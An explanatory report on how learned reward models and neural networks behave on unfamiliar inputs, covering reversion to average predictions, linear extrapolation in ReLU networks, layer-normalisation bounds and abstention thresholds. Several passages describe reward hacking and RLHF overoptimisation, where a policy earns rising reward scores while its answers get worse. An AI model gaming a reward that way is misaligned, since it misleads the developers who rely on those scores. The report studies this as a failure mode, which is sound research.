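# How learned reward models and agents behave on unfamiliar inputs: drift towards average predictions and default caution

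## Reward models, agents and unfamiliar inputs

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good an action or a response is. Engineers build one when they cannot write down a formula for what they want but can collect examples of it, such as past rewards or people's choices between two answers. They use its predictions to pick actions directly or to train another model. No collection of examples covers every situation, and the network still outputs a number when an input is quite unlike its training data. Any system that relies on the network will act on that number. Often, but not always, the number drifts towards the average of the training data. The drift can make the system careful or reckless, depending on what the average favours.

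### An agent that may decline to answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, classifies pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each picture, the agent can name one of the ten classes or abstain. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining.

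The reward model in this set-up takes a picture $x$ and outputs eleven numbers, one predicted reward for each action. Its training data consist of pictures, actions and the rewards those actions earned, and training shrinks the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. Here the policy is to take the action with the highest predicted reward:

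$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_a f_\theta(x)_a$$

If the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for "automobile" and negative rewards for the other nine classes, the agent answers "automobile". If all ten class predictions fall below the prediction for abstaining, it abstains. The same comparison decides whether it abstains on blurred or odd pictures, since nobody has written a separate rule for them.

### Distribution shift

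Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, describes it as training on one distribution, $p_0$, and deploying on a possibly different one, $p^*$. An out-of-distribution input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce.

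In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the rule that links inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". If the label "dog" were redefined to include foxes, $P(y \mid x)$ would change, so this would not be covariate shift.

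Covariate shift is the milder case in one respect, because a model that had learned the true rule everywhere would lose no accuracy. Real networks do lose accuracy, since training constrains them only where there were examples. Kang and colleagues study only covariate shift, and they limit their claims to high-dimensional inputs such as images and text.

### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. The best it could do is the output with the lowest average training loss, which Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution:

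$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The formula depends only on the training labels $y_i$ and the loss function $\mathcal{L}$, not on the inputs. Two networks trained on the same data with different losses can therefore have quite different constants, as a toy dataset of five animal photographs shows.

| Photo | Species | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
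| 1 | cat | 3 |
| 2 | cat | 4 |
| 3 | cat | 5 |
| 4 | dog | 8 |
| 5 | dog | 10 |

With squared error and weight as the label, the best constant guess is the mean, 30/5 = 6 kg. The average loss on these five photos for any constant guess $c$ is $6.8 + (c-6)^2$, so guessing 5 kg gives an average loss of 7.8 and guessing 6 kg gives the minimum, 6.8.

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The best constant prediction matches the label frequencies in the training data, here 60% cat and 40% dog, and gives an average loss of about 0.673. Predicting 50% for each class gives 0.693. Predicting 90% cat every time gives 0.984, because the two dogs each get a probability of only 10%.

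With a Gaussian likelihood, the network predicts a bell curve for the weight, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss (leaving out constants) is $\log \sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. The best constant curve has the overall mean, 6 kg, and the overall variance, (9 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 16)/5 = 6.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg. (The appendix of Kang and colleagues labels this formula with the symbol for the standard deviation, but it gives the variance.) Given a clear photo of a cat, a good network might predict 4 kg, give or take 1 kg. The constant curve is much wider because it also has to cover the difference between cats and dogs.

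The cross-entropy and Gaussian constants show uncertainty through a roughly even spread over classes or a wide curve. The squared-error constant gives no such sign, so "6 kg" looks the same whether the network derived it from the picture or fell back on it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on why networks fail outside their training range, argues that such a fallback is in some respect more dangerous than an absurd prediction, because a plausible mid-range number raises less suspicion.

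Most reward models with numerical rewards train on squared error or something close to it, so the constant they drift towards on unfamiliar inputs is the average reward of each action in the training data. For the CIFAR-10 agent, that average is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

### Three things called conservative

Researchers use "conservative" and "cautious" for properties that have no necessary connection.

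"Cautious" sometimes describes a prediction near the average. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Kang and colleagues, uses "more cautious" in its abstract to describe the best input-independent prediction for many common losses. The word fits reasonably well when a classifier's probabilities spread out or a predicted Gaussian widens.

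In reinforcement learning, "conservative" usually describes an estimate below the true value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that learn only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Such agents tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. The method adds a training term that lowers value estimates, so that the learned policy's expected value under these estimates is a lower bound on its true value. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) applies the idea to language models and defines a conservative reward model as one that consistently avoids overestimating reward on unfamiliar inputs.

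In everyday speech, a conservative choice is a low-risk action, such as abstaining. In this sense, "conservative" describes what the agent does, which depends on how all the predictions compare with one another.

The five animal photos show that a near-average prediction can still be an overestimate and lead to a risky action. Suppose an agent can name the species, earning +1 if right and −0.5 if wrong, or abstain for 0, and the training data record what each answer would have earned on each photo. "Cat" is right three times in five and earns 0.4 on average, while "dog" earns 0.1. Now the agent gets a photo of a dog in thick fog, and the reward model outputs exactly its training averages. Its prediction for "cat" is 0.9 too high, because the true reward for that answer is −0.5. Since 0.4 is the largest of the three predictions, the agent answers "cat" instead of taking a certain 0. With the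 penalty of 4 from the CIFAR-10 task, the same fallback would have led it to abstain.

### Confident mistakes, and the finding of 2016

For a long time, the usual view was that networks make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and few researchers expected their predictions to become vaguer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. Some of the paper's authors had seen this in their own systems.

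In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search. They started from random images, kept those to which a trained network assigned the highest probability for some class, mutated them, and repeated. Within 50 generations, the search produced patterns that people can't recognise but that a network for handwritten digits labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A larger network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with noise-like images. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over all classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Images with regular patterns fooled the network much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

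These images came from a search for inputs that produce high confidence. They show that such inputs exist, but not how a network behaves on strange inputs that nobody has selected.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well a classifier's confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They took ordinary classifiers and recorded the highest class probability for each input as its confidence, using both held-out data of the familiar kind and foreign data. They compared the two with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random foreign one. A score of 50% means that confidence is no guide to familiarity, and 100% means perfect separation.

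Confidence was misleading on its own. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it mostly gave familiar digits higher scores, so the AUROC was 90%. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. A classifier of film reviews averaged 62% on product reviews, where the lowest possible value is 50%, and its AUROC was also 95%. Confidence was barely higher on familiar data when the unfamiliar data resembled it. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* was 93% confident on weblog text, with an AUROC of 61%.

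The older view and the 2016 result are therefore compatible. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs is often high in absolute terms but usually lower than on familiar ones. The classifiers Hendrycks and Gimpel tested moved only part of the way towards the optimal constant solution. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of each class, so a classifier that fell back fully to the label frequencies would give a top probability of 10%, whereas these gave the scenes 72%.

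The method has held up moderately well on harder tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes it as a baseline for a standard ImageNet classifier, where it scores between 73% and 92% on five unfamiliar datasets, with an average of 84.6%. Kang and colleagues treat the 2016 finding as a special case of a broader pattern they call reversion, in which predictions move towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become less like the training data, whatever the loss. They report reversion on eight datasets, along with some exceptions.

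### Why shift is routine for reward models

Training a language model with a reward model produces inputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model, whereas an image classifier may go months without receiving a very strange picture.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model, now called the policy, towards answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, known as the reference policy. The policy still moves away from the starting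 model, but the reward model was trained only on that model's answers.

A preference-trained reward model gives each answer a single score $R$. Its loss on a pair of answers is $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of $\log 2$ whatever that score was, so the loss does not favour any particular average reward for the model to revert to. Applying results about numerical rewards to preference-trained models therefore requires further evidence.

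Ackermann and colleagues treat the policy's movement as covariate shift, in which human preferences stay fixed while the answers change. They show that even with unlimited preference data, the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has changed. This assumes that no setting of the network reproduces human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption. The practical result is overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse in people's judgement.

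Unlike fogged photographs, the policy's new answers are a selected sample, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what its designers intended, as optimisation that reaches into regions where preference data constrain the reward poorly. In this respect, training a policy is more like the evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues than the tests of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Good average results on unselected inputs may therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model handles the policy's answers.

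Developers have planned around the problem for years. For its *Llama 2* language models (2023), Meta collected preferences in weekly batches. It gathered new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning, reasoning that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to those answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a social chat system with 15 successive model versions, gives figures for this. A reward model trained on all batches so far picked the preferred answer in the next batch 56% to 62% of the time for one kind of conversation data and 50% to 55% for the other, where chance is 50%. The next reward model, which had also trained on that batch, was right on 63% to 74% of it. Changes in the policy probably don't explain the whole gap, since users and topics also change between batches. Version 12 provides more direct evidence. The reward model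 for user traffic scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, one measure of user engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that optimisation had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%.

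Distribution shift is not always harmful, however. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers adjusted a reward model's probabilities on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the policy. They checked all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in a run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the reward model was conservative in that it did not overestimate. The test was mild because the policy was small and the run was short. The policy learned from groups of eight answers, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all were wrong, which left almost no training signal.

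## Proofs about what neural networks predict far from their training data

A proof can cover every input, however far from the training data, whereas tests of a reward model cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. But proofs are possible only for models simple enough to analyse. Existing proofs show that some models' predictions settle back to a fixed value, others grow without limit, and a few models extrapolate correctly. The outcome depends on the architecture, the training loss, and whether an unfamiliar input is larger than the training inputs or merely different from them.

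### A Gaussian process returns to its default

A Gaussian process is a statistical method for fitting a function to data. It starts from a default prediction, the prior mean, and adjusts it near the training examples. A kernel, $k(x, x')$, measures how similar two inputs are, which determines how far the influence of each example reaches. With prior mean $m$ and a single noise-free training example $(x_1, y_1)$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

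$$\hat f(x) = m + \frac{k(x, x_1)}{k(x_1, x_1)}\,(y_1 - m)$$

The fraction is the share of the gap between the default and the label that the prediction covers at the new input. At the training example, the fraction is 1, so the prediction equals the label.

This example uses a popular kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The prior mean is 6 kg, the average weight of the five animals in the previous section, and the only training example is a 10 kg dog.

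| Distance from the training example | Similarity | Prediction (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 8.43 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 6.54 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 6.00 |

With more training examples, the prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to each example. The weights do not depend on the new input, and every similarity goes to zero with distance, so the prediction still returns to 6 kg.

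The user chooses this default, and it isn't necessarily the optimal constant solution. With a prior mean of 0, the same prediction would fall from 10 kg to 0 kg. A Gaussian process reverts to the average label only if the user sets the prior mean to that average, for instance by subtracting the average from all labels before fitting.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for radial basis function networks, an older kind of classifier that scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every class score approaches zero, so the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. This default is also built in, so on the animal photos it would be 50% cat and 50% dog, although the label frequencies are 60% and 40%. The paper describes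 finding a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. Its main result is that ReLU networks, the kind most people use, give high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

### ReLU networks carry on in a straight line

Many networks pass the numbers in each layer through a function called ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $a$ multiplies $\sigma(z)$ by $a$, and multiplication by a weight matrix has the same property. A ReLU network without biases, the constants that layers usually add, therefore satisfies

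$$f(ax) = a\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

If such a network gives an input a score of 2, multiplying that input by 10 raises the score to 20, whatever data the network was trained on. Biases disturb this proportionality less and less as the input grows, because multiplying an input by $a$ has the same effect as dividing all the biases by $a$ and then multiplying the output by $a$.

Hein and colleagues work out the consequence for classifiers. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input moved outwards from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes linearly with distance, and the class with the largest slope pulls away from the rest. Suppose the two leading scores start level and rise by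 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of distance. At distance 10 the gap is 1 and the leading class has a probability of 73%. That probability rises to 99.3% at distance 50 and 99.995% at distance 100.

They prove that the top probability approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof assumes that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region, an assumption that is unlikely to fail by accident. An agent that abstains whenever its top probability falls below a threshold would never abstain far out in such a direction. Dividing all scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, would only make the problem start further from the training data.

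Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because it assumes inputs can grow without limit and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also does not establish how far away the last region begins.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that the straight line can begin close to the training data. Their proof uses a link between networks and Gaussian processes. Consider an infinitely wide network trained on squared error in tiny steps. Averaged over its random starting weights, its predictions equal those of a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 and a special kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

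$$\Theta(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x') \rangle$$

This kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another. For ReLU networks, it grows with the size of the inputs. If it instead faded with the distance between inputs, wide networks would return to a default, as the Gaussian process above does.

For a two-layer ReLU network in this setting, the slope of the prediction in any fixed direction from the origin approaches a constant. At distance $t$, the slope differs from that constant by at most an amount proportional to $1/t$. Xu and colleagues tested networks of other depths and widths, and in each case a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range. As a result, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions extrapolated badly.

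Far from its training data, a reward model of this kind would not default to an average prediction. If reward rose towards the edge of the data, predicted reward would usually keep rising beyond it, and an agent choosing the highest prediction would move in that direction.

### Small features and the constants that remain

The identity $f(ax) = a\,f(x)$ also holds for $a$ below 1. If the features in some layer of a bias-free network (the numbers that layer passes on) shrink to a tenth of their size, so does the output. Kang and colleagues base their theory of reversion on this case. They consider only inputs of length at most 1, so an input can't be unfamiliar because it is very large. In their explanation, unfamiliar inputs produce small features, so the network's constants determine the output.

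The theory concerns a network of $L$ layers without biases,

$$f(W; x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1} \cdots \sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)) \cdots)$$

that sorts inputs into two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The sign of the output is the predicted class. The product $y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$.

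**Familiar inputs have large features.** Suppose the trained network gives every training example a margin of at least $\gamma$, and suppose its layers together can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $C_0$. An output of size $\gamma$ then cannot come from very small features, since the later layers could not have enlarged them enough. Proposition 4.1 makes this precise for new inputs from the training distribution. The average length of the features in any layer is at least

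$$\frac{1}{C_0}\,\big(\gamma - \text{terms that shrink as the training set grows}\big)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $C_0 = 4$, the average length is at least about 0.25 on a large training set.

**Each layer responds to little more than one direction.** Theorem 4.1 builds on earlier results showing that, among networks that classify the training data with a margin of 1, gradient flow is biased towards those with small weights. In deep networks, small weights go together with weight matrices that are nearly rank one, and a rank-one matrix responds to only a single direction in its input. If that direction is $(1, 0)$, features of $(0.9, 0.1)$ produce a signal of 0.9, while features of $(0.1, 0.9)$, which have the same length, produce only 0.1. Later layers cannot make up for the weaker signal, because together they can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $C_0$.

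The theorem supposes that unfamiliar inputs have, in some layer, an average component of at most $\epsilon$ in the direction to which the layer responds. It then bounds the average size of their outputs, up to constant factors, by

$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where $C_2$ is a constant. A small $\epsilon$ should give a small output, but the printed bound does not deliver this. As the number of layers grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, so the bound stays near $C_0$ even when $\epsilon$ is zero. No input of length 1 or less can produce an output above $C_0$ in such a network anyway. The proof in the appendix passes through a better expression for the part of a layer outside its main direction, $\sqrt{C^{2/L}(L+1)/L - 1}$, which does go to zero with depth. For $C = 1$ it equals $1/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.1 for a network of 100 layers. The proof then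 replaces this expression with the larger one. The idea of the theorem may well survive a repair, but the result would be strong only for very deep networks.

**The bias depends on the hardest examples.** If the features vanish in a network without biases, the output is 0. To study what remains in a more realistic network, Kang and colleagues add one bias $b$ to the last layer. Proposition 4.2 states that training pushes this bias in the direction of

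$$\sum_k y_k$$

where the sum runs only over the margin points, the training examples with the smallest margin. The exponential loss explains why. An example contributes to each training step in proportion to $e^{-y f(x)}$, so as the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margin come to dominate all others.

Suppose a training set has 600 positive and 400 negative examples. If the margin points are six positives and four negatives, their labels sum to +2 and the bias becomes positive, matching the majority class. If they are three positives and seven negatives, their labels sum to −4 and the bias favours the minority class.

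Even when the label mix agrees, the proposition gives only the sign of the bias, not its size. The optimal constant solution for this training set under the exponential loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.2. But in the proof, the bias and the weights keep growing throughout training, and only their direction converges.

### Gaps between the theory and a reward model

Two steps in the argument are unproven. First, Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs miss the direction to which a layer responds. Their reason is that training never optimised the network for such inputs. Second, they state as a condition that the margin points have the same label mix as the whole dataset. This may not hold in some cases, because the margin points are the hardest examples, and a class that is difficult to recognise could easily supply more than its share of them.

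Their measurements of feature lengths and accumulated constants in trained networks support both steps on ordinary distribution shifts, but adversarial images, which an attacker optimises to cause errors, break the pattern. This is roughly what one should expect, because the theorem does not rule out an optimiser finding unfamiliar inputs that line up very well with the weights. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers also come from an optimiser.

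The part about training has a smaller gap. The lemma on rank-one matrices assumes that gradient flow reaches the best solution overall, the one with the smallest weights for the required margin. The results that Kang and colleagues cite guarantee only that it reaches a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. A stationary point can be worse than the best solution, and its matrices need not be nearly rank one.

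The theory's remaining assumptions do not match the reward models that motivate it. The theory covers ReLU networks without biases (apart from the single one in Proposition 4.2), trained by gradient flow on the exponential loss, with two labels and inputs of limited length. The reward model for the agent that can abstain on CIFAR-10 images has eleven outputs and uses squared error. Squared error has no margin points, because training adjusts the weights for predictions that are too high as well as for those that are too low.

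With squared error, the errors on the training set sum to zero once training has converged, because otherwise changing the last bias would lower the loss. The last bias therefore equals the average label minus the average contribution of the features. It matches the optimal constant solution only if that average contribution is zero.

For example, the predicted reward for the answer "automobile" should be +1 for pictures of automobiles and −4 for all others. One network could have a bias of −4 and features that add 5 for automobiles and nothing for other pictures. A second could have a bias of +1 and features that subtract 5 for everything except automobiles. Both fit the training data perfectly. If the features vanish on a badly blurred picture, the first network predicts −4 and its agent abstains, while the second predicts +1 and its agent answers "automobile". Kang and colleagues found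 that the constants of their trained networks were close to the optimal constant solution, so training is unlikely to produce the second network, but fitting the training data does not rule it out.

### Bounded outputs, normalisation and high dimension

According to *Exactness at Inference*, predictions diverge in regression networks that have unbounded outputs and no normalisation, typically with few input dimensions. They converge where something limits the output or the features. The paper gives three examples: softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities; layers that normalise features; and high-dimensional inputs so distant that the network outputs little more than its bias.

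This is broadly right, but limiting a network's output does not by itself make its predictions revert to the average. The classifiers in Hein and colleagues' theorem use softmax, so their probabilities cannot exceed 1. Yet far from the training data, the probability of a single class approaches 1, when the probabilities should move towards the label frequencies.

Layer normalisation can provably limit a network's predictions far from its training data. It subtracts the mean of the numbers in a layer and divides the result by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the incoming numbers by ten leaves the outgoing ones unchanged. This breaks the rule $f(ax) = a\,f(x)$. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, the predictions of ReLU networks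 can grow without limit after training on certain finite datasets. If at least one layer is normalised, then for any finite training set, the average prediction over random starting weights stays within a finite bound across all inputs.

The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, for certain datasets, some of the best-fitting weight settings give arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalisation. In infinitely wide networks, gradient descent from a random start avoids those settings.

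A finite bound can still be loose. Suppose a reward model normalises its features just before a linear output layer. Layer normalisation without a learned scale and shift gives a list of $n$ numbers a length of $\sqrt{n}$, so the score can differ from the output layer's bias by at most $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of that layer's weight vector. With 4,096 features and a weight vector of length 0.5, the maximum difference is 32. If scores on familiar answers lie between −3 and 3, an unfamiliar answer could score ten times as high as the best familiar one and remain within the bound.

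In practice, bounded predictions can be more accurate. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-out proteins in the same size range, networks with and without layer normalisation explained about the same share of the variation, roughly 60%. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% and those without it explained 31%. Extreme predictions were usually wrong on this data. Bounded predictions would be less accurate on data with a steady upward trend, because they level off.

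High dimension brings the theory closer to reversion proper. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that in very high-dimensional spaces the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, so all inputs look about equally similar to the network. They offer this as a link to the findings of Kang and colleagues and do not derive reversion from it, but a simplified case takes only a few lines. Let every input have a similarity of 1 to itself and $c$ to every other input. With a prior mean of 0, as for wide networks, and $n$ training examples with average label $\bar y$, the Gaussian process formula gives

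$$\hat f(x) = \frac{nc}{nc + 1 - c}\;\bar y$$

For the five animal photos and $c = 0.5$, the prediction is 5 kg. With 5,000 photos of the same average weight, it is 5.999 kg, practically the training average of 6 kg, so the prior mean has almost no effect. The prediction returns to the prior mean when similarity fades to zero, because the training examples lose their influence. If similarity instead levels off at a positive value, each example keeps a little influence, and together they pull the prediction to their average.

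The simplified case is too extreme because the network predicts the average for every new input, even a clear photo of a cat. A useful network needs a kernel that separates familiar inputs from one another but becomes flat for unfamiliar ones. Ziomek and colleagues argue only that this is plausible for some inputs in high dimensions.

### A plateau need not be the average

Small experiments on functions of one variable show how far a prediction that levels off can be from the average training target. *Exactness at Inference* fits $x^2$ with networks of 64 hidden units, trained on inputs between −3 and 3. The largest target in that range is 9, and the average is 3 if the inputs are spread evenly.

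The network with sigmoid units, whose individual outputs lie between 0 and 1, does level off on both sides, but near 20 and 23. Both values are more than twice the largest target in training. The plateau depends on which hidden units remain active at each extreme and on their output weights, so it can differ between the two sides.

The ReLU network's predictions continue along a straight line, roughly $6x - 9$ on the right, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. The predictions of a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, also grow in both directions. They reach about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000. In a check across several widths, predictions grew on both sides for 14 of 15 GELU networks. In the remaining network, every input weight was positive after training, and the predictions on the left returned to the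 output bias.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, found something similar for a deeper network. They trained five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, which are bounded like sigmoid units, to reproduce $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the predictions followed a smooth curve that eventually levelled off. The average error was 155.9% of the average size of the target. The network would have done better by reverting to the average of $\sin x$ over the training range, which is 0, because a constant prediction of 0 would have had an error of exactly 100%.

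All these networks have a single input, so they do not contradict Kang and colleagues' claim, which is about high-dimensional data. But they show that a stable prediction on unfamiliar inputs can still be much higher than any value in the training data. If that prediction is a reward, the agent will favour the action about which the data provide the least information.

### When correct extrapolation is possible

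Xu and colleagues prove that wide two-layer ReLU networks can also predict correctly on unfamiliar inputs if the true function is linear and there are enough training data, covering every direction from the origin. The network's straight lines then have the correct slopes. The guarantee fails if one input variable was always positive in training or never changed. They compare this to a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur.

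The choice of input features can have the same effect. When Aguilar and colleagues gave their network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, the error outside the training range fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. Every new value of $x$ landed on the same circle as the training data, so none of the test inputs was unfamiliar in terms of these features. An input can be far from the training data in its raw form and close to it in the features that matter, or the reverse.

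The training data often cannot reveal which features are right. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (in root mean square) on the training range and by any amount outside it. Someone has $n$ observations from the training range, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and must decide which function produced them. For the less favourable of the two functions, the probability of a correct decision is at most

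$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100 observations, this is 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it is 99.4%, so more data can help as long as the functions differ at least slightly on the training range. If they agree there exactly, the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data. Two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out data may for the same reason behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs, with one reverting and the other diverging.

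The most optimistic recent theorem avoids this difficulty by making strong assumptions about the true function. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region constrain their values elsewhere. The training inputs come from a box with sides from −1 to 1, and the test inputs can come from anywhere in a larger box, whose size depends on how smooth the function is in each variable. With $m$ training examples, the worst error in the larger box falls roughly as $m^{1 - 1/p}$, where a smaller $p$ gives a faster rate but requires a smoother function or a smaller box. For $p = 1/2$, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about ten, leaving aside logarithmic terms and noise.

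High dimension helps here too, for a different reason. In the functions that Adcock and colleagues consider, later variables matter less and less, so the box can extend further in those variables. Networks trained in practice extrapolated well on the paper's examples of a wing-weight formula and a fluid-flow problem.

The theorem concerns the best fit within specially constructed families of tanh networks, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find that fit. Its smoothness requirement also excludes many reward functions. In the CIFAR-10 task, for example, the true reward for naming a class jumps from +1 to −4 wherever the correct label changes, so it cannot be holomorphic.

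## When an average prediction produces a cautious action

If reversion is complete, the reward model outputs each action's average training reward for a badly blurred picture. Whether the agent then abstains depends on the size of the rewards and on where the training data came from.

### The abstention threshold

Let a right answer earn +1, a wrong one $-c$ and abstaining 0. Suppose also that the training data give the reward of every action on every picture, which is possible when engineers know the correct labels. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the pictures, naming it is right on that share and wrong on the rest, so its average reward is

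$$p_k - c\,(1-p_k) = p_k(1+c) - c$$

Abstaining averages 0. The agent therefore abstains only if the average is negative for every class, which means (own arithmetic)

$$p_k < \frac{c}{1+c} \quad \text{for every } k$$

In the CIFAR-10 task, $c = 4$ and the threshold is 80%. Each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the pictures, so choosing any one class earns an average reward of 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, the figure that Kang and colleagues give. The agent therefore abstains. They also tried these rewards on real images.

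Now suppose that 90% of the training pictures show automobiles, with the rewards and the loss unchanged. Naming "automobile" then averages 4.5 − 4 = +0.5 (own arithmetic), which beats the 0 for abstaining, so the agent answers "automobile" on every picture that triggers full reversion.

The threshold dates back to Chow's rule (1970), which concerns a classifier that is penalized 1 for an error and a smaller amount $d$ for declining to answer. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, the classifier should decline when its highest class probability is at most $1 - d$. In the CIFAR-10 task, the reward is 5 lower for a wrong answer than for a right one and 1 lower for abstaining, so $d$ is 1/5 and the threshold is again 80%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for language models that may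 decline a question.

The table gives the threshold for several penalties. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many equally common classes a dataset needs before a fully reverted agent abstains.

| Penalty $c$ | Threshold | Equal classes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never abstains |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 |

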